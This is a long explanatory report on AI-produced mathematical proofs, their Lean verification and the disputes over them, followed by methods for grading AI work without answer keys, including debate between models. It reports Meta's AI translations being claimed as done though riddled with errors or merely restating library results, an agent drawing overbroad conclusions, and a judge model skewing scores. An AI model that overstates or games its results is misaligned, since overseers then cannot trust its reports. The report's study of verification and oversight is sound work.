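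The same paper describes a failure that is better evidence of a practical problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon found serious faults. Meta had claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but a reader, Jack McCarthy, could not find one without a fatal error. Another reader found that in algebraic geometry, the system had proved only what Lean's standard library already contained. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

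### Whether the theorem, the paper and the ideas hold up

The theorem is very probably true. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. Anders Hansen, one of the critics of the translation, also thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The main remaining risk is a mistake in the formal statement or its definitions. Those are short enough for many experts to read, and nobody appears to have reported such a mistake since September.

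Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether the paper is correct, and they don't identify an error in it. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the company has published one proof that software has checked but nobody has written up for people, and another in ordinary mathematical language that nobody has fully checked. OpenAI describes the Lean files as formalisations of the paper's "results", which is accurate for the main theorems, but a reader could easily think the files also formalise the paper's reasoning.

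Mathematicians can ignore the paper if they only want to know whether fluids can break down, but not if they want to use its pressure bound in new work, because Lean has checked a different bound. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said at a meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

Few people, if any, understood the proof in the weeks after it appeared. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR in September that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He said that for now it "doesn't teach us much", but he thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

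Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement on 11 September. They complained that AI companies and mathematicians want different things, but they did not dispute the theorem. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

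In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), he published the proof as Lean code and admitted that he did not yet fully understand it. Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that it was correct. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof one did not understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin."

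Calegari's view is reasonable if someone then explains the proof. Once an answer is verified, mathematicians know which side of the question to work on and can look for a simpler argument without fearing that none exists. But explaining a proof is slower than being first to find one, and it gets less recognition.

### What the model did without help

Lean can't show where a proof came from, and that matters to anyone who wants to know how capable OpenAI's model is.

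The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the basic approach of looking for an outside force that drives the fluid to a breakdown. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took it up about a year earlier, working with Alpöge and Anthropic's models. By 15 August, they had proved that an outside force can cause a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Mathematicians saw this as a key step towards Navier–Stokes.

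OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster alleges that the company knew more about his methods than it has admitted. He told NPR that the "they" who knew might be the agents rather than a person. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's chatbot in their work. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using their prompts, models or proof. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports Bubeck's statement that the company's system had solved its own version of the Euler problem by totally different means, but adds that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

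OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, and that no one accessed specific user data. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Outsiders can't check any of this because they can't inspect the training data or the agents' records.

By OpenAI's own account, the model had help. People chose the problem and assigned different versions of it to different groups of agents. After one group solved the Euler problem with no outside force, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents could read a saved copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's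 published work.

None of this means that people supplied the proof. OpenAI says its later prompts drew on the agents' own results, and specialists with the same published ideas had not yet solved the problem. The evidence supports a claim about a large, guided system with a great deal of computing power, but not about what one copy of the model could do alone. A fairer test of one copy would follow First Proof, where the organisers ran the model on problems the developer had not chosen.

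### 722 manuscripts

A famous problem attracts experts who will check the result without pay. Jason Rute made this point in the forum discussion that Freeman started in January, eight months before OpenAI's announcement. He was not worried about a false Lean proof of a Millennium problem, because the community would quickly examine it and expose any trick. He worried far more about "the little theorems" that would not get that attention.

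On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without them could contain errors.

Even when a result has a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. At one working day per result, one specialist would need about three years to check 722 results. If 2% of the formal statements were wrong, about 14 results would be proofs of something other than what the manuscript claims, and nobody would know which ones. Reading the arguments, at two weeks per manuscript, would take one person almost 30 years.

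Mathematicians can share the work, but they have their own research to do, and few are expert in both Lean and the relevant field. Many of the manuscripts may never get a careful reader. Errors could then spread as people and models build new proofs on unchecked results. A wrong definition in a shared Lean library would be especially harmful, since every theorem that uses it could mean something other than what was intended.

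### The state of verification in late November

OpenAI's Lean proof is public, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, the case that OpenAI's theorem leaves open. If the new proof holds in the setting of the prize problem, it would refute statement A or B, and mathematicians would no longer need OpenAI's proof to know that the equations can break down.

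That paper had not yet passed the same checks. Hindustan Times reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not yet released. No one outside the two teams had reported confirming that the Lean statements behind this proof and the Riemann proof match the real problems. For its Yang–Mills claim, OpenAI had already asked a committee of five physicists to make that comparison.

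## The Yang–Mills proof: checking by an appointed committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but physicists calculate them by approximation, and mathematicians had never shown that an exact quantum version exists in four-dimensional space-time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem is to prove that such a version exists and has a mass gap, meaning that any disturbance of empty space must have at least a certain amount of energy. Light has no such minimum, but physicists need a mass gap to explain why the strong force acts only over short distances.

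On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first half, existence, which the company described as a subproblem of a larger result. According to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, the larger result concerned the existence of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, and "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles.

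OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists instead of publishing it, and left them to decide when to release it. The first two dates in the table come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | The model produces a written Yang–Mills proof | Nothing |
| 16 October | OpenAI finishes the Lean version | Nothing |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the result | The announcement |
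| 10 November | The committee accepts the existence proof | The Lean files and the committee's assessment |
| 25 November | The committee releases everything else it holds | The written proof and other material |

### How OpenAI chose the committee

OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and chair the committee, and he recruited the other four members, according to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), a Russian article in Троицкий вариант — Наука. The four were Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook University.

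The committee members knew the subject well. In 1973, Gross and Frank Wilczek published one of the papers that established asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the strong force at very short distances. Douglas had reviewed earlier work on the Yang–Mills problem in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (2004). Jaffe helped found the Clay Institute and wrote the official description of the problem with the physicist Edward Witten. Critics objected that only Jaffe specialised in rigorously constructing quantum field theories.

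The members also had something to gain if the proof was right. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the experts it had gathered would get credit for the explanations they wrote. Explaining a proof that failed would earn them little credit. This doesn't mean the prospect influenced anyone's judgement, and the committee did publish findings that were awkward for OpenAI. But OpenAI picked the chair and let the chair pick the other members, so outsiders had no say in who judged the claim.

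### What the committee checked

A computer can determine whether a Lean proof is valid, so the committee's main job was to find out whether the theorem in the Lean files was the one OpenAI had announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version agreed with the written proof.

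A formal statement of this problem can easily fail to capture the intended problem. In electromagnetism, the field F comes from a potential A by the rule F = dA, where d measures how A varies from place to place. Yang–Mills theory adds a term, F = dA + A∧A, which makes the field act on itself. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* reports that its own draft statement of the problem stores A and F independently and does not require them to obey this rule. A two-dimensional toy model can satisfy the draft's existence requirement. Someone could therefore prove the statement in Lean without constructing Yang–Mills theory.

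The theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim had a milder weakness. In a later statement with the same title as the first, dated 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said the theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed.

The committee said it was satisfied on 10 November and published the Lean version, which Mint puts at around a million lines. The members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page text. If they had started on the day of the announcement, they would have had to read about 76 pages a day to finish by 10 November.

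The committee could accept the theorem without understanding the paper's text, because software had checked the steps of the Lean proof and the members had checked the statement. But their acceptance doesn't show that every argument in the text is sound, since the text could differ from the Lean proof, as it did in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

### Whether the theorem solves half of the prize problem

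Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI's claim about the prize problem is misleading. He cites a footnote in the official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof establishes only this weak form of existence.

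The limit arises because mathematicians can't easily construct the theory directly in continuous, infinite space-time. One approach starts with a grid of points in a finite box, where the calculations involve only finitely many variables. The mathematician then shrinks the grid spacing toward zero, expands the box indefinitely, and has to show that the results converge.

Compactness is a way to show that a limit exists without finding it. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on does not converge, but it stays between −1 and 1, and every sequence that stays within such bounds has a subsequence that converges. Here the odd-numbered terms converge to 1 and the even-numbered terms to −1. Compactness guarantees that some limit exists, but not that it is the only one or that it has the properties you wanted.

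Those properties matter in physics because a theory might describe interacting particles on every grid and lose the interaction in the limit. Jaffe and Witten mention a simpler kind of field. Physicists can write down equations for an interacting version of it, but mathematicians have proved that no such version exists in five or more dimensions.

A mass gap can vanish in the limit too. Suppose the smallest possible disturbance in a box of width L has energy 1/L. Every box has a gap, but the gap shrinks towards zero as the box grows, and the theory in infinite space has none. This is why Jaffe and Witten say a proof needs a gap "uniform in the volume", meaning one that stays above the same positive number however large the box gets.

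According to the footnote, a compactness proof would be acceptable if it also established properties of the limit "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". The axioms are basic requirements for any quantum field theory, including that energy is never negative and that events too far apart for light to connect them are independent. If both the axioms and a mass gap are required, anyone who uses compactness to prove existence must also prove the mass gap, which is the other half of the problem. If they are only examples, a proof of the axioms together with other properties of the limit might be enough.

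The second reading seems more natural to me. The main text of the problem defines existence in terms of the axioms and lists the mass gap separately. But a theory that satisfied only the axioms would not qualify, because the text also requires that the theory behave at short distances as asymptotic freedom predicts and that its fields correspond to the quantities in the classical equations.

The dispute is therefore over what OpenAI's theorem proves about its limit. Woit says OpenAI established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable to it. The committee says the submission passed the committee's tests of whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory. A specialist can compare those tests with Jaffe and Witten's requirements one by one, because the Lean files are public.

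Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* also reports that the accompanying paper does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique. This gap alone should not disqualify the result, because Jaffe and Witten describe two-dimensional theories with two different solutions that both satisfy the axioms, and they count both as existing. The headline also overstates the article's contents. The article reports only one physicist, George Ellis, as doubting the claim itself, while Vishnu Jejjala of Wits University treats the result as evidence that models can carry out long technical arguments towards a fixed target.

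Jaffe and Witten, who wrote the footnote, have both responded favourably. Jaffe sat on the committee that accepted the existence proof, which is good evidence that he doesn't think the footnote rules it out. In comments that Mint reported, Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" but did not say that it solves the existence part. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off".

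Witten also pointed out that the result builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. He thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s, but he knows of no comparable head start for the mass gap. The committee found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction depends on. A reader could therefore easily mistake the completion of an old programme for an entirely new approach.

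OpenAI accurately called the existence of Yang–Mills theory "part of" the problem and did not claim the whole prize. But Woit complains that the announcement left out the mass gap, so only readers who already knew the problem could tell what was missing.

### The claims about QCD and the Standard Model

The committee's verdict of 10 November covered pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the force fields but no matter. OpenAI had put more emphasis on QCD, which includes quarks, and on a "unified completion of the Standard Model". A reader who heard that physicists had confirmed OpenAI's result could easily have assumed they had confirmed its claims about QCD and the Standard Model too.

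According to Jaffe and Witten, QCD must have a mass gap, confinement and chiral symmetry breaking to describe the strong force. Confinement is why nobody ever sees a single quark on its own, and chiral symmetry breaking accounts for the behaviour of light particles called pions. A proof that an exact version of QCD exists would be a major result, but it wouldn't establish any of these properties. After the committee released the rest of the material, Woit found nothing in it about confinement or light pions.

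The "completion" is a theory based on the symmetry SU(5), which physicists have long studied as a way to combine the three forces of the Standard Model. Woit mainly objects that OpenAI's version has no Higgs field. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field gives mass to the particles that carry the weak force, which is why that force has a short range. Without it, the theory has no known way to reproduce the observed weak force. Woit adds that even with a Higgs field, the simplest SU(5) theory disagrees with experiment.

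OpenAI's phrase has some basis, because physicists sometimes use "completion" for a theory that stays well defined at arbitrarily high energies, and SU(5) contains the symmetries of the Standard Model. But the word also implies that the larger theory behaves like the Standard Model at the energies tested so far, and nobody has shown that this one does. Even if Lean confirms every step of the SU(5) proof, that won't establish that "completion" is the right word for the theory.

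In late November, the committee was still far from finishing its assessment of either claim, and no finished assessment by anyone else is known.

### Secrecy before verification

OpenAI handled the results of 26 October differently in each field. It published the mathematics outright. In computer science, its model produced a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. OpenAI released that output at once and asked experts, including the people who had proposed the hypothesis, to explain the result. It left the release to the experts only in physics. The computer science case shows that a company can appoint experts without keeping the proof from everyone else.

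Mathematicians had already set up a body, AGMAI, to advise on such releases. In September, OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, and they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. According to *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group's nine members, who include Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Martin Hairer, another member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that restricts their public statements.

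AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material, but it could only advise, and OpenAI had been accused of ignoring its advice before. AGMAI had opened its first recommendations by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports a complaint that OpenAI had overlooked this recommendation. The complaint came from the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies.

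The physicists had the power that AGMAI lacked, and at first they used it to keep the proof private. Hindustan Times reported that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. By 5 November, mathematicians were pressing them to publish. Lausson (2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*) reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week but that the 1,147 pages would have to wait.

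The committee explained its reasons more fully on 25 November. Its members had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's claim, and they thought they were responsible for checking the material before distributing it. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, and they argued that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed the value of checking first. They compared the delay to the one at arXiv, the website where physicists post new papers, which holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them.

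The comparison leaves out that arXiv doesn't publish a paper's title and summary while holding it. OpenAI had already told the public what the proof established, so the delay withheld only the evidence. Outsiders waited 15 days for the Lean files and 30 for the text, and until then specialists who doubted the announcement had little to examine. With earlier access, they might also have found the weak theorem themselves, just as members of a Lean forum in January found the faults in a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem.

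The delay also gave five people exclusive access to a text that others wanted to study. In *Getting Access*, written while the text was still secret, Woit accused them of keeping the proofs for their own use. Within hours of the committee releasing the Lean code, other groups began using AI agents to write their own explanations of it, so there was even less reason to withhold the original text.

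The committee changed its approach on 25 November. Its members still thought a short, fixed delay was justified, but they accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. They called for an open discussion among physicists, preferably under a professional society, and promised not to delay any more releases until that discussion had taken place. They then published everything they still held, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of.

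Releasing a proof immediately doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have been posting their work on Yang–Mills theory publicly. They also claim a proof in four dimensions, but according to Woit it consists of tens of thousands of unchecked pages. An expert committee can help readers by working out what such a proof establishes. OpenAI could have had that help without the month of secrecy by waiting for the committee's assessment before announcing the result, and then publishing the claim, the proof and the assessment together.

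## Work with no answer key: expert panels and adversarial critique

The committee that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could rely on Lean to check the individual steps, but most expert work has neither software to check it nor an answer key. Two good business plans for the same company can recommend different things, so someone has to read each one and decide whether it is good enough.

### Research graded by the people who posed the question

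In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then graded what the agents wrote using a conference review form.

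One question was whether adjusting a language model's internal weights could change and combine its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data change harmlessly. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments and web access.

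The personality paper scored 2 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent working on the alarm had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He knew from his own research that the signals the agent tried do fail, so the agent would have earned marks under an answer key that listed those failures. He rejected the paper partly because its general conclusion didn't follow. The agent had also proposed a simpler alarm, which closely resembled published methods. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data.

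David Africa, who graded the personality paper, objected to how the agent measured traits. The agent trained a model on, say, cheerful text and counted cheerful words in the model's output, so a model that had picked up only the vocabulary would do well. He also thought the agent had chosen its five traits without a good reason, and he found the writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

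The agents handled the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed servers. But they abandoned ambitious ideas after small tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. This doesn't show that it can tell good research from bad, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

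Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators guessed the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median was 30%. At that rate, both papers would still have failed 49% of the time. The graders' reasons are stronger evidence than the number of failures. The team saw many of the same faults when it gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, but it reports no score from the original authors for that attempt.

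The graders are co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put this in a real review. A referee who had never seen Africa's own paper could not have made that criticism. But most of the faults he and Nguyen listed are visible in the text, and the team has published both reviews in full.

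The team works mostly at universities and the UK's AI Security Institute. The philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences paid for the project, and OpenAI supplied credits for testing its own model. Some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

Ordinary peer review would have kept the graders blind, but it is unreliable. On two occasions, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would disagree on 37.5%. A developer can also exploit this luck by submitting many papers and mentioning only those that are accepted.

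### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether a model's office work, such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck, is as good as a professional's. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. Other members of the same occupation then ranked two or more pieces of work for a task, without being told who or what had produced each one.

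Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model equal to the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if they tied on 10% of tasks and split the rest evenly, the model would score 55%.

OpenAI sells a competing model, so it had no commercial reason to put Claude first. But it chose tasks that can each be done on a computer from complete written instructions, without asking a colleague anything. When the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required.

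Professionals care about presentation, as Arena voters do. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check the appearance of its files, among other things, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The graders may also have recognised some models, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two professionals who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. Suppose one piece of work really is better and each grader independently picks it with probability p. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, which makes p about 0.82. A majority of three such graders, the number OpenAI had grade each sample of a model's work, would be right about 92% of the time. In practice, some disagreement reflects taste, which adding graders can't resolve.

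GPT-5's work could still be useful even when it lost to a professional's. When other experts re-examined tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", while in 23% they preferred the model's work.

Those results are for models from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as a leader in professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, its own adaptation of OpenAI's tasks. By the Arena's rating formula, Sol would win about 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early. Astra beat Sol on two other tests of office work. A rating gap between two models doesn't show how either compares with a professional, so these figures can't be used to update the 47.6%.

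### Checklists, scores and rankings

Graders can compare two reports without saying what makes a good one, but to mark a single report they usually need a rubric, which lists the qualities to look for and how to score them.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, used rubrics to test models on business decisions in Europe. The authors work at Sovrano AI, which recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product development. The specialists wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on and spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers. Two of them graded each answer blind, in three ways:

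- They scored it from 1 to 5 on domain knowledge, fit with local rules, reasoning, communication and practicality.
- They marked it against a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements, which the question's author had written in advance.
- They ranked it against the other answers.

Suppose the task is to plan the closure of a warehouse in Germany, and the checklist requires the plan to consult the works council, which represents the staff, before any dismissals. Two graders can easily agree on whether a plan does this, but one might give the plan's reasoning a 3 and the other a 4. The checklist could also penalise a good plan that the checklist's author hadn't thought of, such as keeping the warehouse open and subletting half of it.

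The researchers count a question as solved if the answer averages at least 3 on the five qualities and meets at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. On a subset of 33 questions, the specialists solved 92.4%.

That gap overstates the specialists' advantage. Each specialist had also written the question and its checklist, so it's not surprising that their answers met 94.9% of the requirements. On the five qualities, which they didn't tailor to each question, the specialists averaged 4.33, while Fable 5 averaged 4.15 on 32 questions with specialist answers.

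The way the specialists wrote the questions also lowered the models' scores. They had to revise each question or checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the requirements as judged by another model, which took about 30 attempts on average. Because 60% is also the pass mark, they were in effect looking for questions that a model would fail. As with Humanity's Last Exam, such a filter can favour faulty material, in this case checklists with requirements that a good answer doesn't need. A manager therefore can't use the solve rate to estimate what share of ordinary questions a model would handle well.

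The rankings support the specialists more strongly. Graders ranked the specialist's answer first 74% of the time, compared with the 14% expected by chance among seven answers. Some graders may have guessed which answer a person had written, and the checklists may have influenced their rankings, but the margin is large.

The researchers measured agreement between graders with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The graders' own rankings had a τ of 0.34, which without ties would mean they ordered about 67% of pairs the same way, close to GDPval's 71%. Graders agreed more when checklists gave them specific requirements to look for. Rankings derived from the checklists had a τ of 0.43, or about 72% of pairs.

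### An LLM judge compared with the specialists

Arnal and colleagues also had an LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade all the answers. The table compares its average marks with the specialists'.

| Model | Qualities, specialists | Qualities, LLM judge | Checklist, specialists | Checklist, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
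| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the specialists did but exaggerated the differences between them. On the five qualities, the gap between first and last was 1.1 points for the specialists and 1.8 for the judge, which scored the three best models too high and the other three too low. On the checklists, it gave all six models lower scores than the specialists did.

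The judge also agreed with individual specialists more than the specialists agreed with each other. For the explicit rankings, τ was 0.47 between the judge and a specialist. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to exaggerate differences, so it may not mean that the judge is better than a second specialist. Their explanation is plausible, because a judge that listed the six models in the same overall order every time, without reading any answers, would often agree with the specialists, who tend to prefer the same models. But it would be wrong whenever a usually weak model gave the best answer.

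In this test, the LLM judge was good enough to rank models, but not to decide whether an answer met a professional standard. With a fixed pass mark, a judge that scores seven points lower than specialists, as this one did on GPT-5.5's checklists, will fail answers that specialists would pass. The researchers tried only one judge, and another might have different biases. The automatic grader OpenAI trained for GDPval agreed with professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

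### What expert graders cost

Grading six answers to one EuroExec question took each grader about five hours, or about 4,130 hours for two graders and 413 questions. At that rate, adding one more model would take almost 700 hours, and Arnal and colleagues warn that the original experts become unavailable over time. The experts received a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in their countries.

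For GDPval, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 over the 220 public tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

People qualified for this work are also hard to find. OpenAI required at least four years' experience and put candidates through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because they needed people who had spent months on one unpublished question, and because grading took days.

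Users face the same cost if they check a model's work before relying on it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, the model's time (M) was about 4.5 minutes, the average review time (R) was 109 minutes, and the chance that the model's work was good enough (w) was 0.39. A professional working alone needed an average of 404 minutes per task (H). The total time, M + R + (1 − w) × H, is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

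GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, but once the professional had checked its work and redone it where necessary, using the model cut the total time by only 11%. The professional would have finished sooner without GPT-4o, whose w was 0.125. The estimate leaves out serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. It also assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad, which many users can't.

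### Debate between models

A grader who knows less than the model needs help finding its mistakes, and another model could provide that help. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human picks the winner. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied whether weaker models could pick the right answer when stronger ones argued.

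Unlike the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the judge of a debate also hears from an opponent with a reason to point out any evidence the first model invented. But the judge still has to decide which side to believe, and a skilled debater may win with a wrong answer if the judge can't follow the dispute.

Marro and colleagues use debate for a narrower purpose. Their judge decides only whether a particular objection is right, not which side has the better answer overall.

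### Errors that a non-expert can check

The procedure, called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, is meant for a time when models know more than the people who test them. Marro and colleagues expect ordinary benchmarks to fail when one or more of these conditions hold:

- People can no longer reliably write questions that are hard for the best models.
- Nobody has trusted answers, because people can't verify even the answers that models propose.
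- People can't judge a long answer as a whole.
- People can't tell whether a question is truly hard or only ambiguous.

First Proof's referees and the keepers of FrontierMath have already met some of these difficulties.

Even when a whole answer is too hard to check, people may be able to check one alleged error in it. A 50-page proof might take weeks to verify, but if someone claims that a formula on page 30 fails for the number 7, a reader can test the claim by putting 7 into the formula. Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness. It has to show that the answer is wrong, and a judge has to be able to check it by reading only a small part of the answer.

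Many faults can't be proved this way. Nguyen's objection to the alarm paper nearly can, because a reader can see in a few sentences that the conclusion doesn't follow. Africa's complaint that the personality paper had little practical use is a judgement about the whole paper. Most business plans also have to be judged as a whole, although a plan that cites a nonexistent law would be easy to refute.

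### One question through the procedure

Suppose model A has to write a question about whole numbers for model B. It asks for the smallest whole number n, positive or negative, for which n² + n + 41 is not prime.

The first stage tests the question. A has to supply its own answer, and B can attack either the answer or the question. B objects that the question has no answer, because every negative multiple of 41 gives a number divisible by 41, and there is no smallest negative multiple. For n = −41, for example, the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The objection is right, so the procedure discards the question. In the experiment, a model had up to five attempts to write a valid question.

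A tries again and asks for the smallest n, zero or greater, for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. Its answer is 40. It lists the values for 0 to 39, which are all prime, and shows that 40² + 40 + 41 is again 1,681. B finds no fault, and the question passes.

In the second stage, B has to answer the question without seeing A's solution. B answers 41, because 41² + 41 + 41 is divisible by 41, and adds a long argument that no smaller number works. A can accept this answer or attack it. A responds that 40 also gives a number that isn't prime, since 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41. A judge can check that multiplication without reading B's argument.

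The two models can now debate the objection for up to five turns each. The other models then vote on whether the objection is right. If they all agree, their verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides. If the person can't tell, nobody gets a point. Here the objection succeeds and A wins. B would also have lost if it had given no answer, or if A had successfully objected that B's argument was too unclear to check.

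### Results on eight models

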